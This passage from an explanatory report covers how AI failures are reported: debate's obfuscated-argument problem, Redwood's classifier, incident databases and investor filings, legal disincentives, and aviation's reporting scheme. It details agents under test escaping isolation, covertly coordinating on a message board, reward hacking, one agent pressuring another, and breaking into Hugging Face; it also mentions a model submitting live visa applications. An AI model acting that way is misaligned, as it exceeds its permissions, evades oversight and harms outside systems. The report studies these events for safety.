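Work on SAEs has continued on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new variant in June and called SAEs a valuable tool. Kantamneni and Marks, who had been on different sides of the argument, also worked together on a replacement, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One copy of a language model describes activations in ordinary words, and a second copy reconstructs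 the activations from the description. The researchers used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't mention it, the kind of discovery McGrath had hoped for from methods without labels.

### Debate and the error nobody can find

Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models defend opposing answers and criticise each other's arguments, and a person picks the winner. The researchers hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to refute.

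In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described tests in which people played both the debaters and the judges. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers found ways to stop most of them. One trick was to use an ambiguous word and choose its meaning later, depending on what the opponent said. Cross-examination prevented this by making the debater commit to a definition.

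Researchers studying debate between AI models could not stop a debater from hiding an error in a long argument. Suppose a dishonest model claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick calculation can show that such a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, which are far harder to find. If the judge can't follow that calculation, the debaters have to break the claim into parts that are easier to check. The dishonest model says there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half.

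The honest model can determine that one of these statements is false, but not which one. Whichever it challenges, the dishonest model splits that range in two again. After ten splits, an honest model that chooses at random has about one chance in 1,000 of having picked the false half every time, and nearly 1,000 more splits would remain. The judge sees a long argument in which nobody has found a mistake. Distrusting all long arguments wouldn't help, because honest debaters often need them too.

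*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why it is hard to keep errors from surviving a debate. A calculation that is short for an AI system can become impossibly long when written in steps that a person can check. Debate is supposed to save time by examining only one path through those steps, so an error on any other path survives. Other methods that break problems into parts may have the same problem. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes compared debate with one of them, which trains a model to imitate a person who can pass subtasks to copies of the model.

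Barnes and Christiano said in the summary at the top of their post that they had no solution. The problem became a standard topic for newcomers to the field, partly through BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, an audio version of the post made for AI safety courses.

In 2025, a group that included Geoffrey Irving, one of debate's inventors, proposed a theoretical answer. In their version, prover–estimator debate, one model splits its claim into smaller ones, and the other gives each a probability instead of having to identify which is false. The first model then has to argue that a particular probability is too high or too low. In the prime-number example, the second model could estimate that the factor is about equally likely to be in either half. That is enough to reject the claim, and the first model can't improve on the estimate if it hasn't found the factor either.

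The theorists proved that an honest debater can win this way with about as much computing effort as its opponent. The proof requires the argument to be stable, meaning small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Some correct arguments may not be stable, and an honest model could then fail to convince the judge. Researchers have disagreed about how much the result should reassure people who rely on other methods of splitting up problems.

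### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory in California, wanted to show that a model could be almost perfectly reliable at one narrow task. One model continued fan fiction, and a classifier was meant to block any continuation in which somebody got hurt. Injuries stood in for the much worse things that a future system might do. Redwood used adversarial training, in which people look for harmful text that the classifier misses and add it to the training data.

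The results Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) reported in May looked impressive. Even before adversarial training, the classifier had reduced the share of injurious continuations from about 2.4% to 0.003%. Redwood also reported that contractors with a special text-editing tool could find a failure every 13 minutes for about $8, roughly 1,000 times cheaper than waiting for one to turn up at random.

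A reader pointed out that this was the wrong comparison, because contractors without the tool would also do much better than chance. Redwood then tested this, and Ziegler and colleagues included the results in the version they presented at NeurIPS:

| Average time to find a failure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

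The tool made contractors only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, although a team member had earlier guessed about ten times. Adversarial training roughly doubled the time an attacker needed, which is a real improvement, but the system was still far from never failing.

In September 2022 Redwood Research published a much less favourable assessment. It had hoped to show for the first time that deep learning could avoid a hard-to-define catastrophe with extremely high reliability, and it had fallen well short. Failures still appeared in random samples, adversarial training had not made them rarer, and some of those that remained were glaring. Redwood did not consider this a proper negative result about adversarial training, because poor choices in its own training process could explain the outcome. That was fair, since a failure is only informative about a method if the method was tested well.

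Redwood knew what it would change about the project, including the definition of the task, but those changes would have meant starting again. It chose to work on simpler problems where it could learn faster. Outside critics later understood that it had largely cancelled the project.

### MIRI's unpublished programme

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, also gave up on a major project. In 2017 it began looking for new foundations for AI that would make systems easier to understand and align from the start. In 2018 it decided to keep most results private by default, partly because they might help other people build dangerous systems. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the effort had largely failed, meaning that its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus.

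MIRI didn't publish the work, so other researchers learned that MIRI had lost confidence in it but not what MIRI had tried or where it got stuck. They couldn't tell whether the whole approach was hopeless or only MIRI's version of it, and another group could spend three years on the same ideas without knowing that MIRI had already tried them. Secrecy may have been sensible if the ideas were as dangerous as MIRI feared, but outsiders can't judge that either.

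### Why some reports changed more than others

The DeepMind team's reputation probably added to its report's influence. The team had built and released a large collection of SAEs, so readers had little reason to suspect it of wanting them to fail. In May 2024, *EIS XIII* had already criticised Anthropic for not showing that its SAE work could compete with other methods on practical tasks. A commenter on DeepMind's report also recalled that he and his colleagues had found simple methods surprisingly strong in 2023, but had published this only as one figure in a larger paper. Both seem to have had much less effect than DeepMind's report. However, by 2025 several other negative results supported a similar conclusion, so it is hard to say how much the team's reputation mattered.

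A clear baseline made the result easier to act on. Anyone with access to a model's activations and some labelled prompts can train a linear probe and repeat the comparison. By contrast, Lindsey (2026) remarked in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It is a good sign that an Anthropic researcher will say this about the company's own product in a routine post. But other developers can take such a general remark mainly as a warning not to trust narrow tests, since they can't use it to choose between training methods.

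It also helped that DeepMind's team could switch to linear probes, which took little compute and already worked. Smith and colleagues suggested using them to monitor models for unsafe behaviour. People working on debate had no such substitute, and fixing the theory took more than four years. A change of direction doesn't always mean that a team acted on a reported negative result, though. Anthropic's team also moved away from trying to decompose whole networks, but the reasons Lindsey gives include models doing more of their reasoning without writing it down and a growing need to investigate misbehaviour.

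Publishing on a forum brought criticism quickly, and in Redwood's case a reader's comment led to a better experiment before the conference. It also seems to have done the researchers little harm. Readers praised both Redwood and DeepMind for their candour, and the moderators of LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, promoted DeepMind's report to a wider audience. The reception was friendlier than researchers in the Springer Nature survey expected for null results, though most of the readers were people who care about AI safety. Smith and colleagues hadn't thought their material suitable for a paper, and they posted it with "TODO" in place of some links.

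## How companies have responded to recorded failures

Smith and colleagues lost little by reporting that a sparse autoencoder did badly on a test, because the result hurt nobody. A company has more to lose when its product has harmed someone or a test has gone out of control. It can acknowledge the failure, fix the system or the way staff run it, and tell other developers enough to avoid the same mistake. The founders of the incident databases cared most about the last of these responses, which has been the rarest.

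### Five official replies

Since 2023, editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) have tagged reports in which a company responds to an incident. A response counts only if it comes officially from an organisation that allegedly built or used the system and at least acknowledges what happened. The editors hoped companies would also explain the cause and the fix, which news articles usually leave out.

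*From Incidents to Insights*, by Richards, Benn and Zilka, examined the responses tagged in the database as of March 2025. Of the 962 incidents, 48 (5%) had at least one tagged response. One incident had 28, and 25 incidents had one each. Only five of the 163 tagged reports met the database's own definition of a response. (The paper once gives the total as 64, but its figure of 97% for reports that failed the definition fits only 163.) No company appeared to have submitted a response itself.

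Many of the other tagged reports recorded what people outside the company did. In October 2023 a New Jersey high school learned that AI-generated nude pictures of its pupils were circulating. The database's 21 tagged responses to this incident covered parents, the school, the police and politicians. Two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. Nobody knew who had made the pictures or with what tool, so no company was under pressure to answer.

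In other cases, companies responded to a journalist's or regulator's request for comment, often by blaming somebody else. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running AI-written articles under invented names, blamed the supplier that had licensed the articles to it. A hospital found that an algorithm for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, made far more errors than advertised. The developer replied that customers could adjust the model themselves.

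The official replies included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. A security company published a report after its patrol robot ran into a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre, and Google made a statement about historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini chatbot. The failures were too visible to deny, and the companies promised to improve. But they hardly explained what they had learned or would do differently, so other developers gained little. Microsoft and the security company responded in 2016, four years before the database opened, so it cannot have prompted their replies.

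Organisations were no more likely to respond when it was clear who was responsible. The same organisation had built and run the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Outside pressure seems to matter more. Detroit's police changed their rules on face recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. Microsoft responded to the Tay incident with a blog post, but opened a formal investigation within a month when one of its products harmed another organisation. Richards and her co-authors suggest that organisations are better placed than individual users to demand a response, though they call this evidence tentative.

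Five replies is a minimum, because volunteers may not have submitted some company statements to the database. A company can also fix a fault without announcing it, and the snapshot predates OpenAI's two explanations of the sycophantic ChatGPT update. Still, by the time of the snapshot, the plan to fill the gaps in news reports with companies' own accounts had clearly failed.

### What the news says was done

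Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, took one news article for each of 9,705 entries in the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. They used a language model to list every reported step that anyone took after the incident, and it found at least one in 71% of the articles. This is higher than the 5% in the earlier study mainly because the newer study also counted lawsuits, arrests and fines.

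Popchanovska and colleagues then sorted the steps using a list MIT had compiled from 831 recommended measures in 13 published frameworks. The list covered things a company can plan in advance, such as testing, staged releases and access controls. It lacked separate categories for much of what happened after real incidents, so the researchers added categories for withdrawing a product or feature, legal action, compensation and commercial restrictions, and denial. They also added types for investigating an incident and for training or supporting people afterwards. Between 37% and 42% of the labels in each database fell under these additions.

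The new categories include some concrete consequences. A tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the data protection authority intervened. The new categories overlap with MIT's, which already mention emergency shutdowns, so the percentages partly depend on how finely the researchers divided the list.

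Denial accounted for 288 of about 24,000 labels, or 1.2%. This probably understates how often companies deny responsibility, because the researchers asked the model for steps taken to deal with an incident, and a flat denial isn't obviously one. They also left out companies' legal defences in court.

Nobody checked whether the companies carried out these reported responses or whether the responses worked. One article produced nine entries for YouTube, including an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels, stricter enforcement and a promise that thousands of people would be looking for harmful videos. A count of responses would make YouTube look unusually active, even though, according to the article's headline, the YouTube Kids app was still showing disturbing videos.

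Using one article per incident also misses later events. An article from the first week cannot cover a repair made six months later, and many engineering fixes never reach the press. To check the extraction, the researchers had a second language model compare 375 of the listed steps with the original articles, and it classified 87% as faithful. Most of the errors came from dropping a qualification, such as recording a step a company said it had taken as one it took, so a promise can be mistaken for a completed repair.

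### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator. Misleading investors can be costly, so these filings are a good place to look for failures that companies would rather not advertise. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) covers more than 7,000 companies and reports that the share mentioning AI risk in their filings rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though the mentions were often vague.

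In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) examined whether company filings disclose actual AI incidents. They matched 307 of 1,389 AI Incident Database incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 to 21 listed US companies. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual reports, quarterly reports and notices of major events from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

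| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit, investigation or other legal matter | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely relevant. In 84 of the 278 cases, it covered both the technology and the type of harm involved, but in the other 194 it covered only one of them. For example, a company whose chatbot had given dangerous advice warned investors about chatbots but not about physical harm.

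Chincholikar and Chawla pre-registered the study, setting out their categories and main calculations in a plan before producing the final results. They also published a hash of the plan, a string of characters computed from its text that changes if anyone alters a word. This lets readers check that the researchers did not redefine "disclosure" later to get a more striking number. The researchers label the analyses they added afterwards, including the comparison of technology and harm, as unplanned.

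The seven disclosed cases mostly involved large sums or formal legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car subsidiary. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content led to a specific disclosure, nor did any of the 57 involving mistakes by generative AI.

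It is unclear whether more serious harm makes disclosure more likely. Companies disclosed 2 of the 42 severe incidents (4.8%) and 4 of the 215 least serious ones (1.9%). With so few disclosures, the study could reliably have detected a difference only if the rate for severe incidents had reached about 13%.

The count of seven is slightly uncertain. A second person who classified a sample of the incidents disagreed with the original label for all three in the legal category, so the true count could be as low as five. The researchers also read every relevant filing for 40 incidents that seemed to have no specific disclosure, and found no missed disclosures. A sample of that size still allows a miss rate of up to about 7%, but even at that rate, companies would have disclosed fewer than one incident in ten.

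### Why silence in a filing is not a breach

A company that doesn't disclose an AI incident hasn't necessarily broken disclosure rules. US law requires companies to disclose what is *material*, roughly what a reasonable investor would probably consider important. For an uncertain event, that depends on how likely it is and how much it could cost. Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounted for 86 of the 307 incidents, but a chatbot's mistake can devastate a family without noticeably affecting Alphabet's finances. During the period studied, the United States had no general rule requiring companies to report AI incidents to investors.

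Some of the companies were only weakly connected to the harm. In 14 cases, the company hosted content or activity that someone else was responsible for, and in eight the record just mentioned it. Chincholikar and Chawla also did not search company websites or investor calls, where a company may have discussed an incident. They therefore do not conclude that any company broke the law.

The results show that investors cannot use these filings to learn how often a company's AI goes wrong. The filings are also a poor substitute for an incident database, because they select for incidents that cause financial damage. They do not cover the 243 incidents that the researchers excluded because the companies involved were private, including some of the leading AI developers.

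### The break-in at Hugging Face

Post-mortems offer much more detail about single failures. The most extensive one so far covers a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI admits that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

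The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security weaknesses. OpenAI had removed some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software service and later used it to reach the internet. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, though the released model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

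Hugging Face discovered the break-in and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked whether its data was affected. On 19 July an alert about strange activity inside OpenAI's systems led its staff to investigate the agents. A day later the staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI had identified the attacker about a week after the worst of the intrusion began, and might have taken longer if the agents had not also attacked OpenAI.

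### Warnings that did not travel

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission | The observation did not lead OpenAI to stop them |
| 27 June | A security alert led to agents that were using the shared service to communicate and move through the network | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
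| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the service, which had crashed | OpenAI rebuilt it, and security tests resumed on 7 July |

By 8 July the agents had rebuilt their message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered, but the staff who answered the alert eight days earlier had identified it. OpenAI had therefore recorded the failure internally, but the record had not reached the people deciding whether to restart the tests, even though everyone involved worked for the same company. Public databases have the same difficulty reaching developers.

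Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes the June alert. OpenAI's shorter public account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), mentions the May observation but not the June alert. OpenAI accepts more blame in this account than in the technical report it published the same day. The technical report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the public account says they "should have".

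OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff acted on it, and on 27 June they let the test continue.

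### An old failure in a new form

OpenAI describes much of the agents' behaviour as reward hacking, and illustrates its public account with the boat-racing program it wrote about in 2016. It had known about this failure mode for almost ten years, and this time its own training had probably made the problem worse. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software, broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the experimental model and found that this sort of cheating had become more common as training went on.

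The test's creators had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in. Giving agents a way to report that a task was impossible might have removed much of the incentive to cheat.

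Outside investigators changed the explanation of why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report emphasises that the agents were looking for answers online. METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had invited to study the agents' behaviour, found that the agents could already produce the answers before the attack. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make their answers look legitimate. OpenAI's public account also acknowledges this, and adds that the effort was pointless. The agents had read about a version of the scorer that checked how they found an answer, but OpenAI's version checked only the answer.

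If agents attack outside systems only to find answers, other developers should be able to reduce the attacks by keeping the answers secret. If agents do it to fool the scorer, they may continue even when they have the right answer, so developers would have to watch how the agents behave throughout a test, whatever their score.

Communication between the agents was the newer part of the failure. OpenAI trains some models to divide up work using an approved tool, and it believes the agents kept doing this in settings where the tool was switched off. One agent noted in its reasoning that it should not harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted on a message board, telling it to go ahead and setting a six-minute deadline, and the first agent complied. Other agents read the board and refused to take part. Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed this kind of pressure.

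### Repairs made and repairs promised

By the end of July, OpenAI had shut down the experimental model and locked away its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. It also stopped running ExploitGym, then paused some training of its newest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The company gave up time and computing power to take these steps, so they are stronger evidence of a serious response than an apology would be.

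Other repairs were less complete when OpenAI described them in August:

| Repair | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitor the reasoning of highly capable models in all training and tests where they use tools | Required |
| Pause the activity after a severe alert unless staff can rule out a problem within 30 minutes | Expected of staff |
| Isolate test environments more strictly from the internet and from each other | Partly in place |
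| Build a tool for stopping a given type of test across the whole company | In development |
| Stop tests automatically if nobody answers an alert | In development |
| Train agents to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unknown agents | Under way |

In the technical report, OpenAI lists both unfinished shutdown tools under the heading "Changes made". A reader who skimmed the headings would overestimate how much had been finished.

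The new deadlines would be a big improvement on the week OpenAI took to notice the break-in, but they may still be slow for this type of failure. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something, and staff then have another 30 minutes to decide. An hour is ten times the deadline one agent gave another before attacking Hugging Face. METR said in a summary on X, quoted by Forlini, that hundreds of agents were using one method of attack within hours of its discovery.

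OpenAI also reports that the models' tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold when it repeated the test with its safeguards for customers, ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This is encouraging for people who use the released product, but it also suggests that the greatest danger may arise inside the company, where researchers switch safeguards off to see what a model can do.

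### What other developers could learn

Outsiders could examine this failure unusually closely because OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 records of agents at work, including their unedited reasoning. In a 91-page report, the investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 70,000 messages and about 700 agents that joined the attack. News reports in an incident database could not have supplied these figures, and the finding about the scorer shows why it helps to let outsiders read the records.

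But their review covered only 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack, but not the warnings in May and June or the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. Only OpenAI has examined those, and in August it was still reviewing how its staff had handled them. The independent review therefore covers the agents' mistakes much more fully than the company's. It also ended before most of the repairs were made, so the reviewers could not confirm them.

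Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents. Without them, another laboratory cannot repeat the test properly or tell how much the wording encouraged the behaviour. Hugging Face had released its own post-mortem on 29 July. It was a few pages shorter than OpenAI's, which was mostly prose, but it included code and evidence from the affected systems and so was more useful to security engineers.

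The flaws in ordinary software were easier to share. OpenAI reported them to JFrog, which makes the service the agents had misused, and helped it test the fixes. At least one flaw received a number in the public list of software vulnerabilities that McGregor had used as a model for the AIID. Any company using the same product can look up the number and install the fix. Nothing similar exists for a model's tendency to cheat on impossible tasks, so a developer who reads about it still has to work out whether its own models do the same and how to stop them.

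In the weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios. OpenAI's disclosure may have led them to check their records or made it less embarrassing to speak up, or they may have disclosed the incidents anyway. The timing alone doesn't show which.

These cases offer little evidence that venues for reporting failures influenced companies. To show that reward hacking was an old problem, OpenAI linked to its own 2016 post and to research on cheating in tests from the AI Security Institute, a British government body. OpenAI's public account mentions no incident database, workshop or public list of failures. The OLMo contest comes closer to showing a traceable effect, but OLMo's developer had helped set up the contest and had agreed in advance to consider the findings.

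## Why companies withhold failures, and what reporting laws have changed

OpenAI published a long account of the Hugging Face break-in, although no US law clearly required it to. Companies usually publish much less about their failures, because a frank account is just as useful to someone who wants to sue them as it is to engineers elsewhere who want to avoid the same mistake.

### Records that can end up in court

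McGregor founded the AIID assuming that companies and governments would build and share their own collections. In June 2026 he acknowledged that this had not happened as he had hoped. He mainly blames tort law, which lets people sue for compensation when someone harms them. A plaintiff has to show a harm, and an incident record by definition describes one. In US lawsuits each side can also demand relevant documents from the other before trial. An engineer who writes down what a chatbot did, why it did it and when the team found out may therefore be writing evidence against the company.

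The risk grew in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction and ordered them to pay damages. About 2,000 similar suits were waiting for the outcome. McGregor takes the verdict as a sign that courts are starting to treat software as a product that can be defective. He also points to Character.AI's settlement over a teenager's suicide and the growing number of suits against OpenAI. The March verdict was about social media, so it doesn't settle how juries will treat chatbots, but a cautious company lawyer would plan for similar verdicts against chatbot companies.

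Regulators want the same documents. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the agency reportedly demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A company that had kept few incident records would have had less to hand over. It is not allowed to destroy documents that the agency has demanded, but it often has no duty to create them.

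Good records can also protect a company. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, argues that companies in court have to show that they acted reasonably. A company that reported incidents, studied other companies' reports and made improvements has written proof of this. Prosecutors seem to take a similar view. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes a Justice Department memo of 3 December that refers companies to guidance calling for rigorous controls and for finding and fixing problems quickly.

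Jeanmarie's argument works best for a company that fixed what it found. A record of a fault that managers knew about and did not fix is very damaging evidence. OpenAI's staff, for example, recorded on 27 June that agents were moving through its network, and then let the test continue. People writing an incident report can't know whether the company will follow it up properly, so the safest legal advice may be to write as little as possible.

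McGregor suggests a compromise in which in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements. The lawyers might tell engineers to make a safeguard keep working in long conversations, without giving them a document describing the person who got hurt. US courts generally protect confidential legal advice, though not the underlying facts. The compromise could make one company's products safer, but other companies would learn nothing from it.

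Companies are much more open about people misusing their products than about their models' own failures. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The institute did list eight reports that OpenAI had published since February 2024 on criminals and state-backed groups misusing its products. Anthropic and Google had published similar material. Reporting that it caught an offender is far less embarrassing for a company than reporting that its model failed on its own, and probably less risky in court.

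### Why ten companies stay silent

Suppose ten companies build similar products, and one of them discovers a serious failure. Publishing a full account would add $2 million to its expected legal costs, for instance by raising its chance of losing a $40 million lawsuit by five percentage points. The account would also save each of the ten companies, including the one that publishes it, $0.5 million. The publisher's gain is

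0.5 − 2 = −$1.5 million

and the gain for all ten companies together is

10 × 0.5 − 2 = $3 million

The company stays silent, although the industry would be better off if it spoke.

An agreement to share failures is likely to break down if nobody enforces it, because each company gains more by keeping quiet while the others publish. If each of the ten companies has one such failure and all of them publish, each gains $3 million. A company that keeps quiet while the other nine publish gains 9 × $0.5 million = $4.5 million.

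A government could encourage companies to disclose failures by limiting their liability. In this example, the expected legal cost of disclosure would have to fall below $0.5 million. A government could also penalize silence, but the expected penalty would have to exceed $1.5 million. Under California's SB 53, the first US state law on reporting serious failures of the most advanced models, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Even a company certain to be caught would lose less money by paying a single fine of that size than by disclosing the failure.

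IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a third option, in which developers would pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in stages as they took part in good faith. It also proposes protection from liability. In the example, a deposit of more than $1.5 million would be enough, provided the organisers could tell when a company was hiding something.

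The example leaves out the public, who may lose far more than the companies do. It also assumes that a company doesn't mind helping its rivals. Leading AI companies compete so closely that one might regard a rival's $0.5 million saving as its own loss.

Companies share some information privately. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an agreement under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Private sharing attracts less publicity than a public report, but fewer people benefit from it. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the companies had put the agreement into practice, so outsiders can't tell whether it has prevented anything.

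### What companies keep out of print

Legal risk is only one reason companies control what their researchers publish. In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, Google asked researchers not to show its technology in a negative light. A manager told one team writing about recommendation systems to take great care to "strike a positive tone".

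Google explained on an internal page that seemingly harmless projects increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. The report came weeks after Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, left Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper overlooked relevant research. Google might have had good scientific reasons to object, but when a review also considers the company's reputation, readers can't easily tell which objection mattered.

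By 2025, competition had become a stronger reason to withhold failures. That April, the *Financial Times* reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made publishing harder. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. One researcher said the company would not allow a paper that made its Gemini models look worse than rivals'.

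DeepMind had also reportedly stopped a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a competitor. Someone close to the company denied that it blocked security research, and said that it published such work after giving the owner of the flawed system time to fix it. A few weeks earlier, DeepMind had allowed Smith and colleagues to publish their disappointing results on sparse autoencoders. Those results reflected badly on a research method but revealed little about how to build a better product, so the company had few reasons to object.

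In December 2025 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI could do to jobs and the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was coming under pressure to act as an advocate for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that a company responsible for putting AI into the world should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. OpenAI also pointed out that it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of the team's work.

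Anthropic gave a different reason in November 2026, after METR had used the company's internal data to assess whether AI was speeding up its research. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

That is a plausible safety argument, since faster progress leaves less time to make systems safe. It also protects Anthropic's commercial lead. Readers can't separate the two motives, but they have the judgement of an outside group that saw the evidence. They have no such judgement of the papers that Google or OpenAI reportedly discouraged.

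Except for the METR redactions, this evidence comes largely from unnamed staff and people who left after a dispute, who may be more critical than their colleagues. It also can't show how often companies suppress results, because a researcher who expects a long argument over publication may choose another subject, leaving no rejected paper for a journalist to find.

### How aviation protects people who report

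Airlines once had the same difficulty sharing warnings. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their clearance to land. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots through an internal reporting scheme, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

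The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded in 1975 with a national scheme for reporting such mistakes. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

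A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller can send NASA a description of what went wrong. An analyst reads it and may call the person for details. NASA then removes anything that would identify the reporter, returns the slip with the person's name on it, and puts the anonymous account in a public database. If the danger is urgent, NASA also sends out a warning.

If the FAA learns of the mistake in another way, the pilot can use the returned slip to prove that a report was filed. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if:

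- the pilot reported within ten days;
- the mistake was unintentional and involved no crime or accident;
- it did not show that the pilot was unfit or unqualified to fly;
- the FAA had found no other violation by the pilot in the previous five years.

Operators must instead report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates their causes. Voluntary confidential reports therefore supplement a compulsory system. US law bars people from using the Board's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but they can still use the facts.

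AI lacks several of these conditions. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, and the FAA can promise not to take it away. An AI company fears private plaintiffs, state attorneys general and several federal agencies, and no agency can promise protection from all of them. The aviation scheme also protects individuals, whereas most proposals for AI would protect companies.

Anonymity would also be harder to provide, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies with the most advanced models. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live US government website, after a practice version of the form failed to load. Almost anyone who followed the news would recognize the company in such a report even if its name were removed. Individual employees could be easier to protect. *Designing Incident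 Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats the anonymity of reporters as a separate design choice from who must report and what happens after a report.

Confidentiality isn't enough to produce good data. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found that voluntary reporting in US health care missed incidents and produced records that researchers could not compare. It recommends combining mandatory and voluntary reports with reports from the public, and having an independent board investigate the most serious cases.

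### What the laws require

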